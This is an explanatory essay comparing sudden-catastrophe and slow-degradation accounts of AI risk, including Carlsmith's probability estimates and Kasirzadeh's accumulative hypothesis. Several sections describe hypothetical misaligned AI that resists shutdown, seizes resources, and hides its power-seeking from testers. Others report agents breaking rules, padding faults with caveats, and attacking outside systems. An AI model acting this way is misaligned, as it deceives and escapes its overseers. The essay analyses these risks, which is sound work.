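# Slow degradation and sudden catastrophe as accounts of AI risk

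## What the two accounts of AI risk say

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm, either through the actions of one system or through the way societies use many of them. Most writing on the subject follows one of two accounts. Writers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced systems under human control, mostly hold the sudden-catastrophe account. They fear an abrupt and very large disaster, which they usually trace to a system that pursues goals nobody meant it to have. Researchers on resilience, sustainability and the social effects of technology mostly hold the slow-degradation account. They fear a gradual loss of resilience, fairness and human capacity across many systems, even if no single system fails spectacularly.

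### The sudden-catastrophe account

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It is misaligned when it works towards a goal that its developers or users did not intend. In the best-known illustration, a superintelligent machine, one far better than people at mental work, is given the harmless-sounding job of making as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), retells it as a chain of steps. The machine acquires computing power, which helps with every later step, and uses it to gain control of factories, energy grids and supply networks. Without any malice, it removes people who might switch it off, because that would stop it making paperclips, and it may even use their bodies as raw material. Each gain makes the next one easier and outside intervention harder, and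 nothing limits the process in the way that a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

The outcome these writers most want to prevent is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms an existential catastrophe could take: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out, in *Concepts of existential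 catastrophe*, that extinction is catastrophic because it comes too early, not simply because it happens, since the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity in any case.

The account of sudden catastrophe goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines able to make themselves smarter would soon leave human intelligence far behind, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that their organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to prevent a catastrophe from such an explosion. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that the greatest danger of AI is that people wrongly believe they understand it. In 2002 Bostrom listed sudden disasters in rough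 order of probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Toby Ord argued more generally in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power to destroy itself has outrun its wisdom. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he also narrowed "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad as a whole.

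### The slow-degradation account

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) surveys the use of AI in farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources. It identifies four possible risks: biased systems that distribute resources unfairly, unequal access to the benefits, failures that spread or arrive from outside, and a trade-off between efficiency and resilience. These risks might also combine.

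Suppose that most farmers in a valley subscribe to the same automated service, which uses soil sensors and satellite images to advise them on what to sow, when to water and how much to spray. Harvests improve. The service was trained mainly on data from large farms, so its advice suits smallholders less well, and farmers who cannot pay for the sensors get no advice at all. Neighbours who used to plant different crops on different dates now plant the same crop in the same week, because that is the efficient plan. The local agronomists find other work. The software never pursues a goal of its own, but after fifteen years a new pest arrives and every subscriber gets the same wrong advice in the same season, or the company closes and they all lose the advice at once.

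The vocabulary for such a case comes from ecology. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) distinguished stability from resilience. Stability is the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working in the same basic way. The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, is very rare for decades and then multiplies until it destroys the mature fir trees. Its population is very unstable, yet the swings renew the forest and so allow insect, predators and trees to persist together. A stable system can also lack resilience. Holling warned that managing a fishery for a steady maximum yield might make the fish more likely to die out. His *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), published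 by the National Academy of Engineering, described this as a tension between efficiency and persistence, which the farmers' single planting week illustrates.

A threshold is a point past which a small further change moves a system into a different state. Holling gave the example of a small crater lake in Italy. The land around it went from steppe to grassland to fir and oak forest, and the water stayed clear of heavy plant growth throughout. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, which seems to have altered the flow of water slightly, a far smaller change than those the lake had already absorbed. The lake's whole ecosystem then quickly shifted to a nutrient-rich state.

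A cascade is a failure that spreads from one connected system to others. Kasirzadeh mentions the breakdown of one power station that brings down a grid, and an AI system whose faulty output other systems take in and build upon. Systemic risk, finally, is risk that arises from how the parts of a system connect, so it can be high while every part works as designed. (European Union law uses the same term in a narrower sense, for dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

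Holling wrote about fish and forests, and sustainability researchers such as Galaz and colleagues applied his concerns to technology. Kasirzadeh links these two lines of work. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms can weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, so slow degradation could lead to existential catastrophe. In a related scenario, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think this could happen without any coordinated takeover.

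Both accounts have now reached general news. In September, CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) covered nuclear war, engineered disease and runaway AI. It also reported that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne, called such arguments "sci-fi". On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment, the slow scenario, as possibly the hardest to stop.

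### Five questions under two labels

Each label combines answers to five questions that people can settle separately: how fast the harm begins, whether an agent or a structure causes it, who suffers it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it happens on a particular date.

A harm can begin slowly and end fast, so the two labels don't fit every scenario. In Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, trust, security and employment erode for years before a cyberattack hits power grids across three continents. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk also covers slow endings. Besides sudden disasters, which he called "bangs", it describes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably away from everything people value. He thought one of these, the erosion of human values by evolutionary competition, deserved serious weight in long-term strategy.

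A harm comes from an agent when an identifiable actor, human or machine, pursues a goal that produces it, and from a structure when it results from the way many actors, machines and incentives fit together. In a report summarised by CityNews, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, imagine humans planning and carrying out an attack in which a pathogen designed with the help of AI is released in several places at once. A person can therefore expect a sudden AI catastrophe while doubting that misaligned agents will cause it.

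Crossing speed with source gives four cases.

| | The source is an agent | The source is a structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | An AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes computers, factories and power supplies | Trading programs react to one another's orders and drive share prices down within minutes |
| **Slow** | An AI assistant learns how each user responds and, over years, shifts their beliefs to serve a goal they never chose | A farming region comes to depend on one automated advice service |

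The two accounts correspond to the top left and bottom right cells, and neither label fits the other two. Trading programs produced a fast structural failure in the American market crash of May 2010. In Kasirzadeh's example of slow harm by agents, assistants built into recommendation systems could put steady pressure on people and adapt it to their reactions. The table also does not classify harms by size. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* recounts how experimental OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Agents caused that harm quickly, but it was far from an existential catastrophe.

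The disagreement about who bears the harm is as much about values as about facts. An existential catastrophe by definition harms everyone, including future generations. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) assumes that lives have positive value, that the value adds up, and that it does not matter when a life takes place. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people on it, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. Almost any recoverable harm looks small by comparison, and the 2002 paper calls the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The same paper concedes that a disaster which humanity survives may be terminal for a persecuted group within it. Galaz and colleagues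 focus on people whose losses a total can hide, and two of their four risks concern unfair shares. Someone who rejects Bostrom's assumption about future lives, or who gives priority to those already badly off, can accept all his factual claims and still rank the smallholders' losses higher than he would.

Whether people can undo a harm depends on more than its speed. The market recovered within the day in 2010. In the Great Lakes of North America, sturgeon, herring and whitefish all collapsed after long periods of heavy fishing and did not recover for decades, even when the fishing eased. This is called hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes more than reversing its cause. Holling reports a similar result from a 17-year grazing experiment in the western United States. Once shrubs and trees had taken enough of the water, restoring the grass required clearing the trees as well as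 removing the cattle.

Some of his examples are more hopeful. Lakes that had received sewage improved after towns diverted it, though slowly, because the nutrients stayed in the sediment. Some badly disturbed systems recovered completely, mostly those that plants or animals could recolonise from outside. The valley's farmers would be in a similar position. They could cancel their subscription in a day and still lack agronomists, but they could hire some from the next valley if it had not come to rely on the same service. The reversibility of AI dependence, meaning whether people could take a task back and how hard that would be, would then depend partly on how many places make the same choice at once. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom makes a related point about predictions of permanent collapse. A ruined civilisation might well rebuild, so a plausible account must explain why it would not.

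For Ord, an existential catastrophe is by nature the decisive moment of human history, so it has a date. Harms from lost resilience may have no date, or a misleading one. Fishermen took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from Lake Michigan between 1898 and 1940. Catches then rose for four years before falling until the species was nearly extinct there by the 1950s. One explanation that Holling cites is that the collapse was triggered by the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. There were very few lampreys at the time of the collapse, but the fishery was probably already taking as much as the trout could bear. Holling thought that without the lamprey, a change in the climate, the water or some other species would have triggered the collapse. A historian can date the lamprey's arrival and the last good catch, but the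 resilience was lost at some point in the decades before, while the fishery showed no obvious signs of a problem.

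## The theoretical case for a sudden catastrophe

No AI system has taken power from humanity, so the case for expecting a sudden catastrophe relies mostly on reasoning about what a very capable agent would do. That reasoning depends on which goals such an agent could have, how it would pursue them, and whether people could stop it in time.

### From a goal to a takeover

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make the program better at losing, but it would not lead the program to conclude that winning, or reducing poverty, was a worthier aim, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

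The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily work out the right values by itself, but it proves little more than that. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that certain goals might still tend to accompany high intelligence in practice. Developers also control much of the process that shapes a system's goals. The thesis does not establish how often training would produce a harmful goal.

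A goal that looks harmless can still cause harm. Kasirzadeh explains the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals share useful sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. She repeats an example that Russell and Norvig attribute in their textbook to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The machine also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't then finish the proof. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up but doesn't plan around the people cleaning it up.

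Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI does not necessarily seek power. Whether more resources or continued operation help a system depends on its objective and the constraints around it. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish today's translation gains little from owning a factory.

The last step in the argument is that people would respond too late. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Sienicki and Sienicki represent the problem schematically as a gap, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), between what AI systems can do at a given time and what developers, governments and other institutions can monitor and interrupt. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control.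 They add that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin of safety.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because openly seeking power would risk detection and correction. It would do so once the balance of risks shifted, for instance after other misaligned systems had disrupted society. A danger that had built up slowly could then seem sudden to people.

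A takeover by such a system would fit Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", because humanity would not get a second chance.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith turned the argument into a calculation. He asked how likely it was that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the question into six claims. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true, so the overall figure is

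P = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × …

where the vertical bar means "given that".

| Claim, by 2070 | Probability, given the claims above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power over people works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
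| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had specific reasons for the lower numbers. He thought collections of specialised programs might do most useful work without any of them being a planning agent. He expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they deceived their testers. He also expected a good number of warning shots, smaller failures that alert people to the problem, before any failure that did a trillion dollars of damage. That much damage would equal about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still far less than the disempowerment of humanity.

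Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the result. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easier to build, and so enters 20 per cent in that row instead of 40, gets 2.6 per cent. Small disagreements about every row can change the result more. A reader who is a quarter less confident than Carlsmith about each claim gets 0.9 per cent, and one who gives every claim 86 per cent gets 40 per cent. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave the same range, from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent but left the six published figures unchanged, so their product no longer matches his estimate.

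The method may also push estimates down. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Eli compared this to a complaint by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as a set of alternative routes to disaster than as a series of steps that must all happen. If a safe future required five successes, each 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance of failure would be 41 per cent. Carlsmith had seen part of this problem. He recast the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, but he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six steps and that the check was weak.

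*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises without the date or the trillion-dollar figure. It separately lists the claims that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, that some will develop misaligned goals, and that some of those systems will seek power. This makes it easier to see which claim a given experiment supports.

Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since people might build dangerous systems for reasons such as scientific curiosity. He also deliberately left out catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, including those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. His estimate would not cover a failure of the farmers' advice service from the previous section, even if it spread across whole continents and millions starved. A reader who lowers the estimate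 to 1 per cent therefore learns nothing about the likelihood of that kind of harm.

The figure also includes damage and loss of human control that build up across many systems over years, provided that misaligned agents cause them and the process ends by 2070. It is therefore better read as an estimate of harm from agents than of sudden harm.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI that this argument depends on. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" despite the enormous changes both brought to societies, and contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They call AI normal to describe it today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to advise on how to treat it.

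Their argument about speed divides the progress of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the adoption of that tool by most law firms is diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts a speed limit on every stage and expects the effects to unfold over decades. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says that AI products must learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning has to happen while doing real tasks inside organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who debated him there, asked whether future systems might learn such skills where data is easy to collect and then transfer them, so that a travel-booking agent would need far less practice at booking travel.

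If Narayanan is right, people would have years to notice and correct a dangerous pattern, and Carlsmith's probabilities for a trillion-dollar failure and for the loss of control that follows it would both fall. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, since a slow start is compatible with many different endings, but it doesn't show that a sudden ending is likely.

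Narayanan and Kapoor also split intelligence into capability, what a system can do, and power, its ability to change its surroundings. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them using this distinction to argue that superintelligent AI would not make human labour superfluous. A program may draft a brilliant legal strategy but be unable to file a document until a firm gives it permission.

Carlsmith discusses a popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. He finds this suggestive but incomplete. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and a single uneducated human would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of human power comes from technology, culture and cooperation. Advanced AI systems might have all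 three, but they would need some way to acquire them.

The disagreement is largely about whether people would hand over control to risky AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers and the companies that deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that market forces will often give them enough reason to do so. Carlsmith expects the least careful companies to release risky systems first, and their rivals to follow or fall behind. A safer method that is more expensive or performs worse puts the companies that use it at a disadvantage, and the worst harms from failure would fall on future generations, who are not customers. His argument is stronger for harms that spread across society than for accidents that hurt a company's own customers.

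The two sides also differ over the use of numbers. In a July 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called probabilities of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. Carlsmith asked readers to treat his figures as very tentative, but thought phrases such as "significant risk" were vaguer and harder to argue with.

### Agents and AI research in 2026

Slow diffusion offers less protection when the developers of a technology are also its first users. An AI company that built a good automated researcher could immediately use it to build a better one, without waiting for other industries to adopt it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that even a self-improving system would face external limits.

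In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found serious faults, they added caveats. They spent less than half of their budget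 for AI model use and broke explicit rules on paper length.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The team acknowledged that Kapoor and Narayanan are known for one side of this debate, and said it had recruited collaborators who did not all share their views. The result shows that agents in mid-2026 could fail badly at choosing and revising research questions, but it doesn't show how long that will last. The same post reports rapid progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making AI systems faster and cheaper to run.

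The paper uses Amdahl's law to explain why progress on those tasks might not add up to an explosion. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If s is 100, research as a whole goes about twice as fast when AI can help with half of the work, and about 17 times as fast when it can help with 95 per cent. The disagreement over explosive progress is then mainly about how large p can become, and evidence from two papers cannot settle it.

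An agent that tried to seize power would also have to be reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Stephan Rabanser, propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). This lag matters for long plans. An agent that performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, completes a plan of 100 independent steps about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

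Unreliability makes a successful takeover less likely and accidents more likely. The research agents broke only rules about papers and schedules, but in the same summer AI models under test accidentally attacked outside computer systems so often that Willison (2026), a software developer, created a blog tag for such cases. Those attacks also weaken the argument from diffusion, because the affected organisations had not adopted the agents.

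### What the argument leaves out

Carlsmith's calculation has no separate term for the condition of society before a misaligned system acts, but that condition still affects the result, mostly through the 40 per cent chance that a trillion-dollar failure grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone. If years of lost trust and skills raised that chance to 60 per cent, the total would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent. The whole increase would count as risk from power-seeking agents, although the agents had not changed. The slow weakening in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would therefore alter the calculation even for someone who worries only about misaligned agents. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, that pressure from the wider economic system can also worsen misalignment itself by leading companies to release systems too early.

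Carlsmith's thresholds can miss severe harm that falls unequally. The $1 trillion threshold measures losses by market value, so it gives little weight to the losses of poor people. If misaligned agents destroyed the entire property of 100 million people who owned $1,000 each, the damage would be $100 billion, a tenth of the threshold. The next claim requires the disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, so the permanent subjection of one continent would not meet it. The thresholds serve Carlsmith's purpose of identifying existential catastrophe, but they are a poor guide to how much harm AI does and who suffers it.

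The argument has more trouble accommodating losses that don't happen at a single moment, because of how existential catastrophe is defined. Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure the human potential that such a catastrophe destroys, but one option he mentions is the value of the best future still open to humanity. Carlsmith objects that, in a loose sense, excellent futures stay open even under a totalitarian regime or a hostile AI, because those in control could choose them, however unlikely that is. On this measure, a society could lose nearly all its influence without losing any potential. Carlsmith also considers defining the catastrophe as a drastic fall in the expected value of the future. That definition would cover a gradual decline, but it would also count discovering that the universe is smaller than people had thought as an existential catastrophe.

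Grey and Segerie describe several systemic risks, including growing dependence on machines for thinking that people used to do themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how permanent disempowerment could follow without an acute disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI, their own ability to direct events weakens, and eventually they have no realistic way to recover it. Each transfer might be sensible and easy to reverse at the time. Sienicki and Sienicki would count the loss as existential only once it was irreversible, and people might not recognise that point until they had passed it.

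## The theoretical case for slow degradation

The case for slow degradation can start from AI tools that do roughly what their makers intended. Its defenders ask what happens to a society when many people rely on such tools for a long time. Some industries have already begun to rely on them. Galaz and colleagues counted $8.5 billion of investment in AI for agriculture, forestry and fish farming between 2007 and 2020, most of it in agriculture.

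*Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), a working-paper version of the same study, explains how each of the four risks arises. It also discusses online misinformation about the environment, which is not on the published article's list. The advice service in the valley described in the first section can illustrate all four risks with a single piece of advice, how much nitrogen fertiliser to spread.

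### Four ways a useful tool can do harm

Suppose that 95 per cent of the farms in the service's training data are large and do best with 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while the other 5 per cent are small and do best with 90. If the service gives every farm the same recommendation and minimises the average squared error, it will choose 147. Large farms get 3 kilograms too little, which hardly matters, but small farms get 57 too much. This biased allocation can happen without anyone being prejudiced. The average error is under 6 kilograms, so a developer who looks only at the average will think the service works well.

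Bias can also enter after training. Galaz and colleagues mention forest carbon models built in Australia and then used in Indonesia, where they caused controversy. Users can also misapply good information. Many farmers with precise maps of their fields put extra nitrogen on the poorest patches, hoping to raise yields, although those patches need less. And because climate and ecosystems are changing, a model that once suited a farm may no longer do so.

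Unequal access comes from fixed costs. If sensors and subscription cost $10,000 a year and the advice is worth $50 per hectare, a farm needs 200 hectares to break even. A 1,000-hectare farm would make $40,000 a year, while a five-hectare farm would lose almost the whole fee. Free sensors would not remove the inequality, because the company would still hold data on everyone's soil and harvests. Galaz and colleagues cite concerns that such companies could use the data to charge farmers different prices or tie them into bad contracts. Automation could also take work from migrant labourers. Similar problems may arise in small-scale fishing and forestry, which employ about 37 million and 41 million people by the estimates they quote.

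A cascading failure would begin with something small, such as a faulty update that doubles the recommended dose. Every subscriber would receive it on the same morning, and by harvest time the mills, shops and lenders that depend on the valley would suffer too. Galaz and colleagues call such events "normal accidents", meaning failures that arise from interactions within a complex system even when people manage each part properly. Connection also exposes farms to attack, because their data are usually stored and analysed elsewhere. In 2019 American prosecutors charged a Monsanto employee with economic espionage over copies of a farming program called Nutrient Optimizer. Someone able to alter such a program, rather than just copy it, could change the dose on every farm at once.

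The fourth risk is that greater efficiency reduces resilience. Suppose the most productive crop would give the valley 10 units of food in a normal year, and a mixture of five crops would give 9. Once in twenty years, a pest wipes out the most productive crop. Over those twenty years, the single crop yields 190 units and the mixture about 178. If the service's task is to maximise the total, it is right to recommend the single crop. But the valley would then have one year with no harvest, which people can survive only if they have savings or can buy food from somewhere that planted something else.

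Over time the four could reinforce one another. Bad advice and high fees push smallholders out, and larger farms buy their land and plant it uniformly. The next version of the service is then trained on data that include even fewer small farms. The families who leave take with them local knowledge built up over generations, which sensors do not easily record.

None of this requires unusual assumptions, and farmers have seen parts of it with older technology. But Galaz and colleagues describe many of the risks as tentative and hard to quantify. They found 339 companies active in these sectors, which shows that the technology is spreading, and only 14 per cent of the companies they checked had published data policies, but neither figure measures harm. The group does not oppose the technology. For *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), Galaz and others worked with Google DeepMind to examine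 how AI might help with eight sustainability problems.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

A valley could lose its smallholders, its agronomists and one harvest in twenty without putting humanity in danger. Kasirzadeh tries to connect such losses to a danger on that scale with her accumulative hypothesis, in which small harms add up until a trigger causes a lasting collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a serious problem. The hypothesis counts only social harms that are "critically significant", so it does not treat every biased hiring tool as a threat to civilisation.

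She uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads and grows, and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. In one feedback loop she describes, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In another, AI replaces routine office work, the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt, and inequality grows.

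Kasirzadeh contrasts this accumulative route with the "decisive" one, her term for the sudden-catastrophe account. On the decisive route, the trouble comes from a single superintelligent system. It would spread its influence everywhere, since every industry and network is useful to it, and accelerate in one direction with nothing to check it. On the accumulative route, the trouble comes from many ordinary AI systems. These disturb particular clusters, such as banking or news, and the effects travel along the links between them. Society suffers setbacks and partly recovers, but its ability to correct itself declines, so each new disturbance is more likely to worsen the existing ones.

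Kasirzadeh calls her scenario for 2040 the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, governments have failed to fund a basic income, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Two rival blocs, one led by the United States and the other by China, run separate technological and financial systems.

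Then the cyberattack blacks out three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, because few believe what the authorities tell them. Errors in AI systems that were tolerable in normal times spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

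The scenario explains well how earlier damage makes later damage worse, but it illustrates the hypothesis less well because its trigger is so large. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, yet a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Showing that accumulation matters would require a comparison with the same attack on a society with high trust, low unemployment and working institutions, which Kasirzadeh does not make. She also does not assign the scenario a probability. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which is a weaker claim than that the two are equally likely.

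### A model of a threshold

Ecologists have a simple model in which slow pressure leads to sudden collapse. Kefi (2013) traces it to work on over-harvesting by Noy-Meir in 1975 and May in 1977, and calls it a classical example. In a common form, with convenient numbers, it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of a resource, such as grass on a pasture, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The first term is growth, which stops when the pasture is full at x = 10. The second is the amount grazing animals eat, which is small when grass is scarce and rises toward a maximum of c as it becomes plentiful, so c measures the grazing pressure. The amount of grass stops changing when growth equals loss. At c = 1.8, for example, x = 1 is one such point because growth and loss are both 0.9.

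As an analogy, let x stand for a society's capacity to cope with trouble (its skills, trust and spare suppliers) and c for the pressure AI puts on that capacity. The table shows what happens as c rises. If a sudden loss pushes x below the tipping level, collapse follows. Recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink by about 63 per cent, in the model's units of time.

| Pressure c | Healthy level | Tipping level | Collapsed level | Largest sudden loss it survives | Recovery time |
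|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.89 | none | none | any loss short of everything | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 5.32 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.46 | 2.15 | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 26 |

As the pressure c rises from 1 to 2.5, the healthy level of x falls only from about 8.9 to 5.8, so someone watching x alone sees a moderate decline. Just above c = 2.604, the healthy state disappears and x drops from about 4.8 to 0.44.

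The collapse is harder to reverse than to cause. If the pressure c returns to 2, a pasture that never collapsed would stand at 7.32, but one that did collapse stays at 0.68. It recovers only once c falls below about 1.79, nearly a third lower than the pressure at which it collapsed. This is hysteresis, which Holling's fisheries and grazing land showed in practice.

The fifth column is the closest counterpart to Kasirzadeh's trigger. At c = 2, x falls to 4.32 after a sudden loss of 3 units and then recovers. At c = 2.5, the same loss takes x below the tipping level, and the system collapses. An observer would probably blame the shock, although the system would have absorbed it a few years earlier.

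The last column suggests that the collapse may come with a warning. Recovery from small shocks slows about fourfold between c = 1 and c = 2.5, long before the collapse. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* explains that the force pulling a system back to balance weakens towards zero close to such a threshold. Disturbances then last longer, so the system fluctuates more widely and each state resembles the one before it more closely. A researcher can measure both effects without knowing the equation.

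These signals are unreliable, though. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* gives examples of model ecosystems that collapse without them. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that the error rates of common indicators could be "quite severe" even under favourable assumptions. Kefi asked whether the signals also appear before non-catastrophic changes, in which case a slower recovery would not show that a collapse was coming.

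The model is only an analogy. Nobody appears to have fitted it to data on AI and society, and Kasirzadeh leaves simulations of her hypothesis to future work. There is no agreed way to measure a society's capacity to cope, and x would in reality be many quantities that change separately. The threshold also depends on the form of the loss term. If the animals ate a fixed share h of the grass instead, the pasture would settle at x = 10(1 − h). Raising h from 0.3 to 0.5 would lower x from 7 to 5, and lowering h back to 0.3 would return x to 7. The equation shows that slow pressure can cause a sudden collapse that is hard to reverse, but it would take evidence about a society to tell which of the two pastures it resembles.

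### Whether a collapse would last

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to COVID-19, which grew quickly from a regional health crisis into a global emergency.

This is a good argument that a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would last. The pandemic reached nearly everywhere, and most economies and supply chains then recovered. Holling's examples give her a better reply than the one she uses. Damaged ecosystems mostly recovered when plants and animals could return from outside, and a collapse of the whole connected world would leave no unaffected places to help with recovery. Rebuilding would be slower but still possible, since survivors would have land, tools and books.

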